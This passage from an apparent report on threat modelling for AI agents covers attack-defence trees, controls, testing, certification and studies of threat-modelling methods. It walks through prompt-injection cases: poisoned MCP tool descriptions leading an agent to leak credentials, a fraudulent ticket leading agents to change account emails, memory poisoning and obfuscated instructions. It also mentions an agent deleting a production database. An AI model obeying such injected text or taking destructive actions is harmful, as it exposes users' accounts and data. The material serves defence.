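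The 2.3% also needs a unit, so suppose it is the chance for one developer in one year. For a company with 100 developers, the same formula gives a chance of about 90% that at least one loses credentials. But the formula assumes that the developers' risks are independent, and they aren't, because colleagues recommend tools to each other. The company might face a lower chance of any theft but a higher chance of one that affects many people at once.

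### Where would real numbers come from?

The main obstacle to using these calculations is finding values for a real tree, rather than running the algorithms. *Attack Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes* (2025) presents methods for comparing what a defender spends with what an attack then costs or how much damage it does, and they handled trees of several hundred nodes. Those trees were randomly generated, so they didn't need values from a real system.

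Schneier expected the values to come from "painstaking research" on the system and warned that they change over time. A locksmith can do this research on a safe by attacking it in a workshop. For a new attack on a new agent, there may be no past cases to count, and a model update can make an old test result irrelevant.

Messe and Shaked (2025), in *AADT*, point out that information is often easier to get for intermediate nodes than for leaves, although the standard approach puts values only on the leaves. In the credential example, nobody may know how often attackers alter a description after approval. The team could more easily install a harmless test server and record how often its instructions make the agent hand over a dummy password, which would give a single measured value for several steps. Messe and Shaked also ask how anyone can be sure that a defence that works today will still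 work later.

Schneider argues that a tree is better than a written scenario because a team can calculate with it. He says in his slides that removing a network allowlist makes data theft eight times more likely, but doesn't show the calculation there. In the tree above, the factor is nine, which is only the ratio of two numbers someone chose, 0.9 and 0.1.

### What survives bad numbers

The ranking of controls can be much more reliable than the estimate of the attack's overall probability. If the chance that a developer installs the server is somewhere between 1% and 20%, the attack's probability lies between about 0.5% and 9%. That range is too wide to support a claim about how safe the system is. But the installation figure multiplies every row of the table equally, so it can't change which control comes first. The same is true of the chance that the agent can read the credentials.

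The comparison therefore depends on only a few guesses. An 85% scanner can reduce the total by at most 85%, even if nobody changes a description later, while the allowlist reduces it by 89%. With the other values unchanged, the allowlist stays ahead as long as the attacker's chance of a usable connection is below about 0.25. The team can investigate whether that is plausible by checking what each address on the list would let an attacker do, without having to defend the exact figure of 0.1.

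The tree's structure can be analysed without numbers. It contains two minimal attacks, meaning sets of steps in which every step is necessary for the attack to succeed. Both include the installation, the credentials and the connection, so completely blocking any of these three would stop both attacks. If only one control protects such a step, that control is a single point of failure. A mistake in the allowlist's settings, for example, would then reopen both paths.

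These results hold only if the tree is right. Schneider's slides include another route for the instructions, in which the server puts them in the tool's replies. Suppose the team leaves this route out, buys a perfect scanner, and perfectly blocks later changes to descriptions. The team would calculate from its tree that the attack is impossible. But if replies carry instructions with an invented probability of 0.3, the attack still succeeds about 1.1% of the time. Controls on steps that every path needs give some protection against routes missing from the tree. The allowlist, for example, would reduce the danger from this one, because stolen credentials have to leave the computer however the instructions arrived.

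Two changes in how the developer runs the server would alter the tree. Without a sandbox, the server could read the credentials directly, so the attacker would not need to mislead the agent and scanning descriptions would not help. If the attacker hosted the server remotely, the agent would send the credentials straight to it in a normal tool call. The agent's allowlist would not stop this, because it would have to include the server's address for the tool to work. A team should settle how the server will run before it debates whether to assign a step 0.6 or 0.7.

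### Can people read these trees?

Schneider cites an experiment by Broccia and colleagues as evidence that practitioners understand and accept attack-defence trees. The results are encouraging, but almost all the participants were students and academic researchers.

Broccia, ter Beek and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments for *Evaluating the understandability and user acceptance of Attack-Defense Trees*. The first, held online, had 25 participants: 11 computer science students, a doctoral student, two professors and 11 researchers, four of whom worked in security. The second, held on paper in a classroom in Florence, had 49 participants, nearly all computer engineering students, and the analysis covers 47 of them. About four in five people in each experiment had never studied the notation.

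After a short training session, the participants judged statements about abstract trees, answered yes-or-no questions about familiar attacks such as a burglary, and extended trees to fit new requirements. Broccia and colleagues set 60% as a sufficient score, based on Italian academic grading.

| Task | Average score online | Average score in the classroom |
|---|---|---|
| Judge statements about abstract trees | 78% | 81% |
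| Answer questions about familiar attacks | 91% | 92% |
| Extend a tree | 61% | 75% |
| Average of the three | 77% | 83% |

A participant who guessed would score about 50% on the first two tasks, so the results for abstract trees are less impressive than they look. On extending a tree, the task closest to what a team does in a workshop, the online group did not score significantly above the 60% threshold. Broccia and colleagues suggest that the online drawing tool may have caused some of the difficulty. Participants in both experiments rated the trees easy to use, with medians of 4.3 and 4.6 out of 5.

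The experiments didn't compare the trees with another method or include any tasks that involved calculating with a tree. Broccia and colleagues also say practitioners might respond differently.

*A limited technical background is sufficient for attack-defense tree acceptability* (Schiele and Gadyatskaya, 2025) cites an earlier study in which people from industry did better with attack trees than with misuse cases, as students had before them. In the paper's own study of 102 students, about half of whom had little technical background, 64% of the trees that participants rebuilt from a written description matched the original on every measure.

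But the students did badly on questions about attack vectors, the separate ways to reach the goal. Those with little technical background got 34% right and the computer science students 45%. Only two questions in an optional quiz covered this topic, and the trees had nothing to do with agents. Still, a team has to identify the attack vectors correctly before it can tell which steps they share, so it would be sensible to have software list them or a second person check them.

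## How do the findings become controls, tests and audit evidence?

A traced attack path consists of claims about a system, for example that the transaction agent will change an account's email address if the triage agent vouches for the customer. For each claim, the team looks for a control that would make it false and a test that would show whether the control works. Records of both can serve as audit evidence.

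### From a step to a control

In Schneider's workflow, the team tags each step with the nearest entry in OWASP's Agentic Top 10 and looks up the measures OWASP recommends for it. The change of address would probably go under identity and privilege abuse (ASI03). The tag narrows the search, but the team still has to check each measure against the attack. Making every agent prove its identity is a sensible measure against ASI03, but it wouldn't stop this attack, because the transaction agent is genuine and would pass.

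It helps to work out what each candidate control depends on. A filter on incoming tickets works only if a model recognises the hidden instruction, however the fraudster words it. Other controls depend on ordinary code, which works the same way regardless of the wording.

| Control | What decides the outcome | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on incoming text | A model's reading of the text | The attacker rewords the instruction |
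| Warning in the agent's prompt | The agent's own model | The model follows the attacker's text anyway |
| Second model that reviews each action | Another model, often reading the same text | One story convinces both models |
| Permission for one task only | The system that holds the data | The task itself needs a dangerous permission |
| Sandbox | The operating system | Someone configures it badly |
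| Network allowlist | The network | An approved address passes data on |
| Separate sessions | The software that starts each session | Free text travels from one session to the next |

Suppose customer 4417 logs in and opens a ticket. The company's software creates a temporary credential for that task, which works only on account 4417 and expires when the ticket closes. The transaction agent has no other credential. Even if the fraudster convinces every agent in the chain that they own account 9052, the account system will still reject the change.

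With separate sessions, one session reads the ticket and fills in a form with fixed fields, such as the type of request and the order number. Another session, which never sees the ticket, acts on the form. A hidden instruction in the ticket might make the first session choose the wrong type of request, but it can't reach the second session. Adding a free-text field for "other notes" would remove most of this protection.

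Teams that connect tools through MCP have to add such limits themselves. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) points out that the protocol specifies how the parts communicate but doesn't enforce authentication, authorization or access control. To guard against malicious tools, Google Cloud's *AI security and safety* recommends both scanning inputs and outputs for harmful content and restricting the tools, by allowing only named ones and setting a policy that blocks them from changing production systems.

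A control can run outside the agent and still depend on judgement. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* specifies a program that sits between the agent and its tool servers and inspects every call and response. An attacker's wording makes no difference when such a gateway checks whether a tool is on a list, but it can defeat a check for injected instructions in a response, just as it can defeat any other filter for them.

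Some steps, such as deciding whether a parcel really went missing, require judgement, and for these the shop has to rely on its refund cap.

### OWASP's six playbooks

OWASP's guide groups its recommended measures into six playbooks, which follow its six questions about an agent. The introduction to the playbooks mentions five. Each playbook sorts its measures into proactive (prevention), reactive (response) and detective (monitoring) steps.

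| Playbook | Threats | A measure that code can enforce | A measure that needs judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reasoning | T6, T7, T8 | Restrict the agent's tools | Check that the agent's goals stay consistent |
| 2. Memory | T1, T5 | Keep sessions' memories apart | Compare new "facts" with trusted sources before storing them |
| 3. Tools and supply chain | T2, T3, T4, T11, T16, T17 | Grant access to a tool only while a task needs it | Score the risk of each action in real time |
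| 4. Identity and privilege | T3, T9, T16 | Make credentials expire quickly | Look for behaviour that doesn't match an agent's history |
| 5. Human review | T10, T15 | Limit the number of notifications | Rank requests by how far the system trusts the agent |
| 6. Several agents | T12, T13, T14 | Allow messages only between roles that need them | Detect rogue agents from their behaviour |

Teams can use the playbooks to find measures they haven't thought of. For example, Playbook 3 recommends destroying a sandbox after each tool call, which removes anything an attacker left there. Playbook 2 recommends keeping snapshots of the agent's memory. If an attacker adds a false entry, the team can then restore a snapshot from before the attack, if it knows when the entry was added.

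However, the playbooks label measures loosely. Playbook 3, for example, lists logging as reactive and automatic suspension of runaway processes as detective. A team that picks one measure under each label could believe it has prevention, response and monitoring when it only has several ways to notice an attack.

OWASP doesn't rank the measures or report how well they work, and some could backfire. For example, playbook 5 suggests giving tired reviewers a short AI-written explanation of each request. If the same injected text reaches the model that writes the explanation, the reviewer may see the attacker's justification presented as the company's own. It would be safer to show facts that ordinary code has looked up, such as the account owner and the address before and after the change.

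Playbook 4 calls for two agents or a person to validate high-risk actions that involve authentication before they are carried out. Changing the address that receives password resets would surely qualify. But two agents that have both read the fraudster's ticket are weak validators, because the ticket could mislead both, just as two filters can miss the same message.

### What should not meet in one session?

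A team can use Willison's lethal trifecta (private data, untrusted content and outbound communication in one session) to rule out some designs before tracing any attack paths. Meta's Rule of Two, published in October 2025, is broader. Its three properties are access to private data or sensitive systems, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally or change anything. Under the rule, an agent should have at most two of these in a session. If it needs all three, it should act only under supervision, such as a person's approval.

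| Design | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| An assistant reads outside email and internal documents, and its chat window loads images from the web | Rejects | Rejects unless supervised |
| A back-office agent reads customers' tickets and changes their account details, but sends no messages | Allows | Rejects unless supervised |
| An agent reads public event listings and reserves free tickets | Allows | Allows |
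| A coding agent reads nothing from outside but can change a production database | Allows | Allows |

The assistant resembles Copilot at the time of EchoLeak. The fraudster could take over an account through the back-office agent, which only the Rule of Two would catch.

Both rules allow the other two designs, which can still do harm. A malicious listing could make the ticket agent reserve 500 seats. The coding agent could delete the database by mistake, as Replit's did. Neither rule covers mistakes, because both are based on the assumption that harm begins with an outsider's text.

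An agent can also get around both rules through its memory. Suppose one session reads a stranger's email and saves a note. A later session reads that note and the payroll, and can send email. The second session has opened nothing from outside, so it appears to lack one of the three properties. The team should treat stored text as untrusted if any session that wrote to the memory had read untrusted text.

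The Rule of Two makes an exception for supervised agents, but supervision is a weak safeguard if reviewers get tired and start approving requests without checking them. For the back-office agent, a credential limited to one account would be a better safeguard than a reviewer who sees hundreds of address changes a day.

### Turning a scenario into a repeatable test

To test the address change, the team creates one dummy account for a victim and one for a fraudster, then submits the malicious ticket from the fraudster's account. The team records the model version, the standing instructions, the tool descriptions and the contents of memory, and restores all of them before each run, so nothing but the model's output should vary between runs.

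The pass criterion should depend on what happened rather than what the agent wrote, because an agent may refuse in its reply after it has already made the change, or announce a change that the account system rejected. Here, the run passes if the victim's address in the database is unchanged. The team can also record whether the triage agent claimed to have checked the customer's identity. That claim means one control failed, even if a later one prevented the harm.

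A control that ordinary code enforces needs a separate and simpler test. The team calls the account system directly with the fraudster's credential and tries to change the victim's address. No model is involved, so the system should refuse every time, and a single accepted request is a bug. The team needs to try different kinds of request but has little reason to repeat the same one hundreds of times.

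Testing a control that relies on a model gives a failure rate. If the true rate is p and runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A system that fails 5% of the time would pass ten runs in a row about 60% of the time, so ten clean runs prove little. To be 95% confident that the rate is below a given value p, the team needs enough clean runs to make (1 − p)ⁿ no more than 0.05.

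| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The number of failure-free runs needed to rule out a given failure rate is roughly 3 divided by that rate. The team should fix the number of runs beforehand, because repeating a failed test until it passes makes the figures meaningless. To allow one failure and still rule out a 1% failure rate, it needs 473 runs.

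The acceptable failure rate depends on how often an attacker can try. At a failure rate of 0.1%, an attacker who makes a thousand independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. For a harm the owners can't accept, the team would do better to add an enforced limit than to run thousands more tests.

These figures also apply only to the attacks tested. If the team runs one ticket 299 times without a failure, the result covers only that ticket, and a real fraudster would write a different one. The team should test many wordings and look at the worst result as well as the average. Schneider's what-if questions suggest some variants. For a poisoned document, he considers an attacker who hides the instruction with lookalike characters or base64 encoding, and another whose document is accurate except for a subtly altered recommendation.

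The team can test what happens when a control fails by switching it off. With the ticket filter disabled, more malicious instructions should reach the transaction agent, so the team will need fewer runs to find out whether the account system stops them. If the address changes, the filter was the only protection.

The tests must also check that the agent fulfils legitimate requests, such as an account owner changing the address on their account. Otherwise, an agent that refuses every request would pass.

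### What should reopen the threat model?

The team has to trace scenarios again when a change creates new attack paths, but rerunning its tests may be enough when the change only alters how often an attack along an existing path succeeds.

| Change | What may be different | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New tool or wider permissions | Possible harms and ways out | Trace the paths that now reach the tool |
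| New data source | Entry points | Trace what its text could influence |
| New memory store, or new users of an old one | Who can plant text and who reads it | Trace paths across sessions |
| New model version or edited standing instructions | How often the model obeys an injected instruction | Rerun the tests |
| New description for a supplier's tool | Text that enters the prompt | Review the description, then rerun the tests |

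A team can miss the last kind of change, the rug pull, because it happens on someone else's server. CIS's *Securing the Integration Protocol* notes that an MCP server can change the resources and prompts it offers as well as its tools. Microsoft's gateway specification includes a "drift alert" for when a tool's schema no longer matches the stored version.

Schneider recommends a similar check, which compares a hash (a short fingerprint) of the tool's schema and description before every call. He adds that the hash won't detect a server that changes what the tool does but leaves the description alone. In that case, the sandbox and network limits have to contain the damage.

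In its voluntary AI Cyber Security Code of Practice, published in 2025, the British government asks developers and operators to model threats, review the results regularly, and repeat the work when someone changes a setting. The code isn't specific to agents, and the attacks it lists, such as data poisoning and model inversion, mostly concern models, so a company could follow that list without tracing what an agent might do with its tools. Sotiropoulos, who wrote the code's implementation guide, is more specific in slides hosted by the US standards agency NIST. He recommends regular attack exercises covering injection, cascades, rogue agents and the supply chain, and warns against assuming that assurance is "one and done". The slides present OWASP's work and aren't US government guidance.

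### Checking every change to the code

In an article for the Cloud Security Alliance, Leath and Huang propose automating part of this revision. Their scanning tool, TITO, reads an agent's source code and looks for model calls, tools and memory. The scan that found the four unchecked data flows took about three seconds. Its most serious finding was an exposed key to OpenAI's service, which they admit any scanner would catch. TITO also found that nothing limited what the model could do with its tools.

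A team can run TITO whenever a developer proposes a change. The tool posts its findings beside the proposed code and blocks the change if a threat reaches a chosen severity. It can also compare the threats before and after the change and show only the new or altered ones.

Blocking changes by severity can miss an attack path made up of less severe gaps, as the article's own example shows. The two sample configurations block changes with critical or high threats, but the four gaps that together left a path open from the chat window to the database were all rated medium. Once the team had fixed the more serious findings, those four would not have blocked anything, unless TITO also rates the combined path, which Leath and Huang don't describe. A team that uses such a tool should read its attack paths as well as its severity ratings.

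TITO produced 204 recommendations for one moderately complex agent. Leath and Huang say that securing the data layer, through encryption and better handling of secrets, would address nearly half of the threats it identified. That may be sound advice, but the number of threats doesn't measure how dangerous they are. Encrypting the database wouldn't stop an agent with a valid credential from reading it on an attacker's behalf.

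They also report that developers who see these comparisons start adding checks unprompted, but give no figures. TITO's analysis mostly covers MAESTRO's lower three layers, because it examines code. It could flag a new tool in the repository, but a supplier's change to a remote tool may leave nothing in the repository to scan.

### An auditable standard

Customers may want evidence from someone other than the vendor. In 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also sells insurance for agents, launched a standard for agents called AIUC-1. The standard has about fifty requirements in areas such as security, privacy and reliability. Requirement B006, for example, is to prevent unauthorized actions by agents. Evidence for it includes the configuration showing which services and MCP servers the agent may reach.

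According to Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm that AIUC has accredited, an auditor examines the vendor's code, configuration and logs, while AIUC runs thousands of adversarial prompts against the agent. The certificate lasts a year, with new tests every quarter. Schneider writes that the auditor issues the certificate, but Schellman (2026), the first firm authorized to do these audits, says that AIUC does.

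In May 2026, OWASP's *AIUC-1* (2026) mapped the standard to the Agentic Top 10, so a vendor can start from a requirement and find the risks it addresses, or start from a risk on its attack tree and find the requirements that address it. A requirement is "primary" if it directly mitigates the core of the risk and "secondary" if it only supports other controls. For example, logging is primary for memory poisoning, which is hard to notice without records, but secondary for goal hijack, where prevention matters more.

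A mapping shows that a requirement is relevant to a threat, but meeting the requirement may not be enough to address the threat. Schneider quotes the document's caveat that it "identifies relevance, not sufficiency", and gives the example of a malicious MCP server, a supply chain risk that maps to requirement E006. That requirement covers checks on companies that supply models, so a vendor could satisfy it without looking into who wrote its MCP server.

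OWASP also listed eight areas where the standard needed new or broader requirements. In May, four of these had no dedicated requirement: communication between agents, agent identity, cascading failures, and the infrastructure for tools. AIUC revises the standard every quarter, and Schneider compared the list with the July 2026 release.

| Area | Applies by default | Optional | Still missing in July 2026 |
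|---|---|---|---|
| Communication between agents | Mutual authentication | Signed messages | Protection against replayed messages |
| Agent identity and containment | None | Cryptographic identity for each agent | Kill switches |
| Supply chain | None | Code signing, detection of changed tool definitions | Signed tool manifests, version control for prompts |
| Cascading failures | Limits on tool calls and transactions | None | Separation of planning from execution |
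| Tool infrastructure | Approved MCP servers, a log of every call | Records of delegation between agents | Checks that tools do what they advertise |
| Monitoring while the agent runs | Monitoring of actions | Sandboxes, policy checks before actions | None listed |
| Resource and cost abuse | Quotas for each tool | None | Alerts for unusual spending |
| Fixed formats for data | Validation of outputs | Validation of data to and from MCP tools | Fixed formats between agent and model |

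The optional column matters most to a vendor that has traced its attack paths. Sandboxing and detecting changed tool definitions are among the stronger controls against a malicious MCP server, but an audit covers each only if the vendor includes it. Schneider therefore advises recording the attack path that justifies each such control. Otherwise, someone who later aligns the company's controls with the standard might remove the only control that blocked that path.

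A certified system could also be vulnerable to the address-change attack. The configuration file would correctly show that the transaction agent may reach the account service, because the agent needs that access to change accounts. It wouldn't necessarily show whose accounts the agent can change. AIUC's adversarial tests might find the attack, but only if they include something like it.

The scope of the audit can also leave out paths. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* notes that the standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to certify, and with which tools and data. The vendor also chooses and pays the auditor. The article's main concern is that AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. It compares AIUC to the credit rating agencies before 2008, which were paid by the companies they rated. AIUC's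 founders reply that they would bear the losses if certified agents failed. That gives them a reason to be strict about harms they insure, but less reason to worry about harms that never lead to a claim.

Outside involvement has since grown. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reported that in October 2026 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants joined AIUC in offering a certification that they call the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. But Sensiba's announcement in November still described AIUC as the body that accredits auditors.

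In a submission to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC itself recommends that assurance for high-risk uses apply to a specific deployment and be subject to renewal. A customer can apply the same standard to a vendor's certificate by checking which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered. If the vendor has added a tool since the audit, the customer should ask for the new attack paths and test results.

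## What have studies of these methods found?

Few studies have tested whether threat modelling methods find the real threats to a system built on language models, and even fewer involve an agent. Two recent studies come closest. One compared three AI-aware methods on one company's email system, and the other tried MAESTRO on an agent that monitors a network. Older experiments measured how well people do with STRIDE and methods that start from an attacker, but on ordinary software.

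### Three methods on one email system

In July 2026, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues compared three methods on a real system at a small or medium-sized company. The system reads customers' emails and PDF attachments and produces customized market reports. Its diagram has 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 external entities. The researchers count three of the processes as LLM-assisted, but their analysis covers four: reading PDFs, handling validated emails, preparing customer records and writing reports.

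The methods came from a June 2025 search of academic papers that returned 337 candidates, of which eight remained after screening. The AI-as-a-Service framework sorts assets into data, model, environment and process, and gives STRIDE-based threats for each. ADMIn (Attacks on Dataset, Model and Input) lists known attacks in each of those three categories. The third is ThreatFinderAI, the method and tool from *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems*.

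ThreatFinderAI is the closest of the three to scenario tracing. The analyst adds AI assets, such as prompts and pre-trained models, to a data flow diagram, then builds attack graphs that show how one step of an attack makes another possible. The steps come from risk scenarios in public collections, including MITRE ATLAS and OWASP's AI Exchange, so the analyst starts from known attacks rather than the team's own scenario. The tool also suggests countermeasures and helps the team estimate the remaining risk.

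The researchers applied all three methods themselves and matched the results to OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications, which is a different list from the Agentic Top 10.

| OWASP category | AI-as-a-Service (STRIDE-based) | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Not found | All four processes | All four processes |
| Sensitive information disclosure | All four processes | Three outgoing flows | All four processes, three outgoing flows |
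| Data and model poisoning | All four processes, all incoming flows | All four processes, all incoming flows | All incoming flows, three outgoing flows |
| Unbounded consumption | PDF reading, report writing | PDF reading, report writing | PDF reading, report writing |
| Supply chain, improper output handling, excessive agency, system prompt leakage, misinformation | Not found | Not found | Not found |

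The tenth category, weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, did not apply to this system.

The STRIDE-based framework missed prompt injection in a system that reads outsiders' emails, but this result depends partly on how the researchers matched threats to categories. The framework includes evasion attacks, which they describe as manipulating outside inputs to change the model's behaviour or bypass the intended processing. An email with hidden instructions seems to fit that description. The researchers left a category blank when the match was unclear. That rule is reasonable, but they were more lenient with data poisoning, accepting that tampering could cover it even though the framework doesn't name that threat either.

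The blank shows that this framework's list doesn't include the name "prompt injection". It is weaker evidence about STRIDE itself, especially because nobody applied ordinary STRIDE to the same system for comparison.

The gaps that all three methods share are harder to dismiss. None identified a supply chain threat, although the system depends on an outside company's models. They all missed excessive agency, which means giving a model more permissions or independence than it needs. They also missed improper output handling, where other software uses a model's output without checking it, as Copilot's chat window did when it loaded EchoLeak's image.

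ThreatFinderAI's graphs did not help it cover more categories than ADMIn's plain list. The graphs may still have been useful, because the table records only whether a method named a category for a component. It would not record, for example, that a graph showed how a customer's email could lead to another customer's data appearing in a report.

The study also leaves out the methods that matter most for agents. MAESTRO was not among the eight methods that passed the screening, and Schneider published his workflow after the search. The system seems to be a fixed workflow with models in some steps, so it has little of the freedom that makes agents hard to analyse. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues call their work exploratory and warn against generalizing from a single case.

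### What did the developers think?

Seven members of the company's development team rated each method on seven points, such as whether it found important threats and how much effort regular use would take. ThreatFinderAI got the highest average on every point. All three methods scored lowest on threats involving people's behaviour, which matches the gaps in the table.

The developers thought the most valuable findings were prompt injection, data poisoning and leaks of sensitive information. One said of leaks through cloud services, "we wouldn't have caught that on our own." To adopt any of the methods, they wanted templates, a short training session and a connection to their existing ticketing system.

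However, the developers had read a report about the methods but had not used them, so their scores for effort are guesses. The report also included the researchers' comparison with OWASP's list, so a developer who rated ThreatFinderAI highly for finding AI threats may just have been agreeing with that comparison. The comments are still useful evidence that developers at this company had not been thinking about some of these threats.

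### Two attacks on a network monitor

Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025) tested MAESTRO on a working agent that they built. Their paper has the same main title as Narajala and Narayan's, *Securing Agentic AI*, but is a different paper. The agent captures network traffic, looks for faults and attacks, and reports to a dashboard. A language model interprets the data and suggests responses. The agent also keeps a history file, which it uses to set how long it records traffic the next time something looks wrong.

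One study used MAESTRO's layers to organize ten threats. It scored each threat from 1 to 3 for likelihood, impact and exploitability, then multiplied the three scores, for a maximum of 27. Resource exhaustion scored highest, at 27, and poisoning of the agent's stored knowledge tied for lowest, at 9. The researchers then tried an attack of each kind.

The first attack replayed recorded denial-of-service traffic at 10,000 packets per second. The dashboard normally updated every 7 to 8 seconds. During the attack, the interval rose to more than 13 seconds according to most of the paper, but one passage gives the increase as about 13-fold.

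In the second, they added 20 false records of severe attacks to the history file. The agent concluded that the network was under heavy threat and recorded traffic for much longer than its usual time, which was 34 seconds in one example. The resulting large file slowed detection and used up memory and processing power. Zambare and colleagues don't report how much longer the recording or the analysis took.

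The second attack is a small example of a chain, because false memories led to resource exhaustion without any change to the agent's code. It also casts doubt on the scores. The poisoning threat ranked near the bottom, so a team that worked through threats in order of score might never have reached it. The researchers had rated it hard to exploit, but after trying it they described it as a low-effort attack. With the top score for exploitability, it would have tied for first place.

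The trial provides less evidence on whether MAESTRO is better than STRIDE. Zambare and colleagues call STRIDE inadequate for agents but didn't apply it to their own. Flooding a process is denial of service and editing a file is tampering, and the "STRIDE per element" grid would have prompted an analyst to check for both. An analyst using the grid might well have missed the link between them, but the study didn't test that.

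The researchers also edited the history file directly. A real attacker would first need a way to write to it, perhaps by sending traffic that the agent would wrongly record as severe attacks. Finding that entry point is the part of the analysis where a team most needs a method. The researchers proposed defences such as isolating the agent's memory, but didn't repeat the attacks with those defences in place.

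### How much do people miss with STRIDE?

The best measurements of people using STRIDE come from *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, in which Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen (2015) observed 57 master's students in computer science at a Belgian university over three years. In the first two years, ten teams analysed all or part of an online newspaper system. They drew data flow diagrams, used the per-element grid and worked through a published catalogue of STRIDE threats.

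Two of the researchers then checked each team's threats. They calculated precision, the share of reported threats that were correct, and recall, the share of applicable threats that the team had found:

- Precision = correct threats ÷ (correct threats + incorrect threats)
- Recall = correct threats ÷ (correct threats + missed threats)

| Measure | First two years (10 teams) | Third year (4 teams) |
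|---|---|---|
| Average number of elements in the diagram | 14.3 | 47.25 |
| Average hours spent by a team | 25.1 | 73.75 |
| Correct threats found per hour | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Precision | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Recall | 0.36 | 0.31 |

The rate of 1.8 threats per hour excludes the time teams spent writing the threats up, and including that time lowers the rate to 0.9. In the third year, the students had first added login and permission controls to the system, and their diagrams were much larger.

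Most of what the students reported was correct, but they missed about two-thirds of the threats, even though they had in front of them the same catalogue the researchers used to count missed threats. The researchers thought the number of applicable threats overwhelmed the teams. Denial of service, which had 20 entries in the catalogue, had the most omissions. Adding a long list of agent threats to STRIDE may therefore not fix it, because people may not get through the list.

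The teams' results also varied widely. One team found 53 threats and missed two, while another found eight and missed 52. Teams that spent more time did not reliably find more threats. The students rated the work as easy or of normal difficulty and seemed unaware of how much they had missed. However, the four teams in the third year wrote better security requirements after using STRIDE than before, when all four had assumed that users would somehow prove who they were.

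These figures don't measure how often STRIDE users would miss an attack on an agent. The catalogue was the answer key, so a threat it omitted could not count as missed, and an attack that combined several entries earned no extra credit. The recall of 0.36 therefore measures how thoroughly students carried out STRIDE, not whether STRIDE's own list was complete. Experienced engineers might also do better than students who had just learned the method.

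### Starting from components or from attackers

The Software Engineering Institute compared STRIDE with two methods that focus more on the attacker, Security Cards and persona non grata. *Adventures in Threat Modeling* (Mead, 2018) describes a study with more than 250 participants, from beginners to professionals. Each team learned one method and applied it to either an aircraft maintenance application or a drone, then learned another method and applied it to the other system. The researchers compared the results with the types of threat professionals had identified.

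| Method | Teams in the reported comparison | Range of threats found | Consistency between teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | 13 | Some types reported far more often than others | Low |
| Security Cards | 23 | Widest | Low |
| Persona non grata | 17 | Narrowest | Highest |

None of the methods led teams to report a majority of the valid threats, and teams using some methods never found certain types. A later summary from the Software Engineering Institute says that STRIDE produces fairly few false alarms but misses a fairly large share of threats, which agrees with the Belgian results. The institute had hoped that its hybrid of Security Cards and persona non grata would be broad and consistent, but the study of that hybrid was inconclusive.

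Schneider's method draws on persona non grata, so this study is the closest thing to a test of scenario-driven work against STRIDE with a sizeable number of people. Neither approach was clearly better. Imagining a specific attacker made teams agree with each other more, but it also narrowed the range of threats they noticed. Schneider's later check against lists of threats might make up for that, but nobody has measured whether it does.

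Mead also points out a problem with judging teams' results against a list of threats made by professionals. Some teams reported many threats that weren't on the list, and these could have been false alarms or unusual ideas. This problem matters even more for a new kind of system, because the experts have less experience with it too.

*Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019), a smaller industrial study, is more encouraging for scenarios. It compared a "risk-first" technique, in which analysts consider risks before looking for threats, with a "risk-last" technique, in which they list threats and then rank them. The risk-first participants found twice as many high-priority threats. They also wrote detailed attack scenarios and discussed whether the attacks were feasible. The risk-last participants found more threats of medium and low priority and finished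 early.

Tuma and colleagues found no difference between the two groups in how productively or how soon they identified high-priority threats, so the risk-first group's larger total may partly reflect the extra time it spent. The study also can't separate the effect of writing scenarios from that of thinking about risk first. Still, its results are some evidence for starting with the most severe harms, as STPA does, if a team cares mostly about a few of them.

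### Scoring against known flaws

Researchers can avoid relying on experts' lists by using a system whose flaws they already know. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (Adamov, Fucci and colleagues, 2026) used two applications that others had deliberately made insecure for training: AzureGoat, which runs in Microsoft's cloud, and VulnBank, a banking application with an AI customer support feature.

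They gave diagrams and descriptions of both applications to two tools. Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool applies STRIDE using a fixed library of threats. Their own tool, ThreMoLIA, uses a language model (here GPT-5) that draws on STRIDE and several newer lists, including MITRE ATLAS. They gave neither tool the list of flaws. An expert then counted a flaw as covered if at least one threat the tool identified described the flaw or the condition that made it exploitable.

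| Flaws | Number known | Covered by Microsoft's tool | Covered by ThreMoLIA at its best |
|---|---|---|---|
| AzureGoat | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| VulnBank, AI customer support | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| VulnBank, everything else | 53 | 35 | 48 |

Microsoft's tool missed every AI flaw, which is strong evidence against relying on it for an application that contains a language model. But the tool can only return what is in its fixed library, so the result doesn't show what a person using STRIDE would have found. ThreMoLIA also uses STRIDE, and 13 of the 23 flaws that made up its lead on VulnBank were ordinary weaknesses unrelated to AI.

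The comparison also gave ThreMoLIA an advantage, because its best result on VulnBank combined two configurations that used extra project documents. With only the data flow diagram, ThreMoLIA covered 46 of the 63 flaws, against 35 for Microsoft's tool. GPT-5 might also have recognised the two applications from its training data, although the researchers renamed them to reduce that risk.

A bigger weakness is that the study didn't count false alarms. It argues that a threat can be valid even if the application has no matching flaw, which is true when a design could still be implemented badly. But if false alarms don't count, a tool that listed every published threat would get a perfect score, and a team would have to read the whole list. Even so, the study measures how many real weaknesses a tool finds, which ASTRIDE's evaluation did not.

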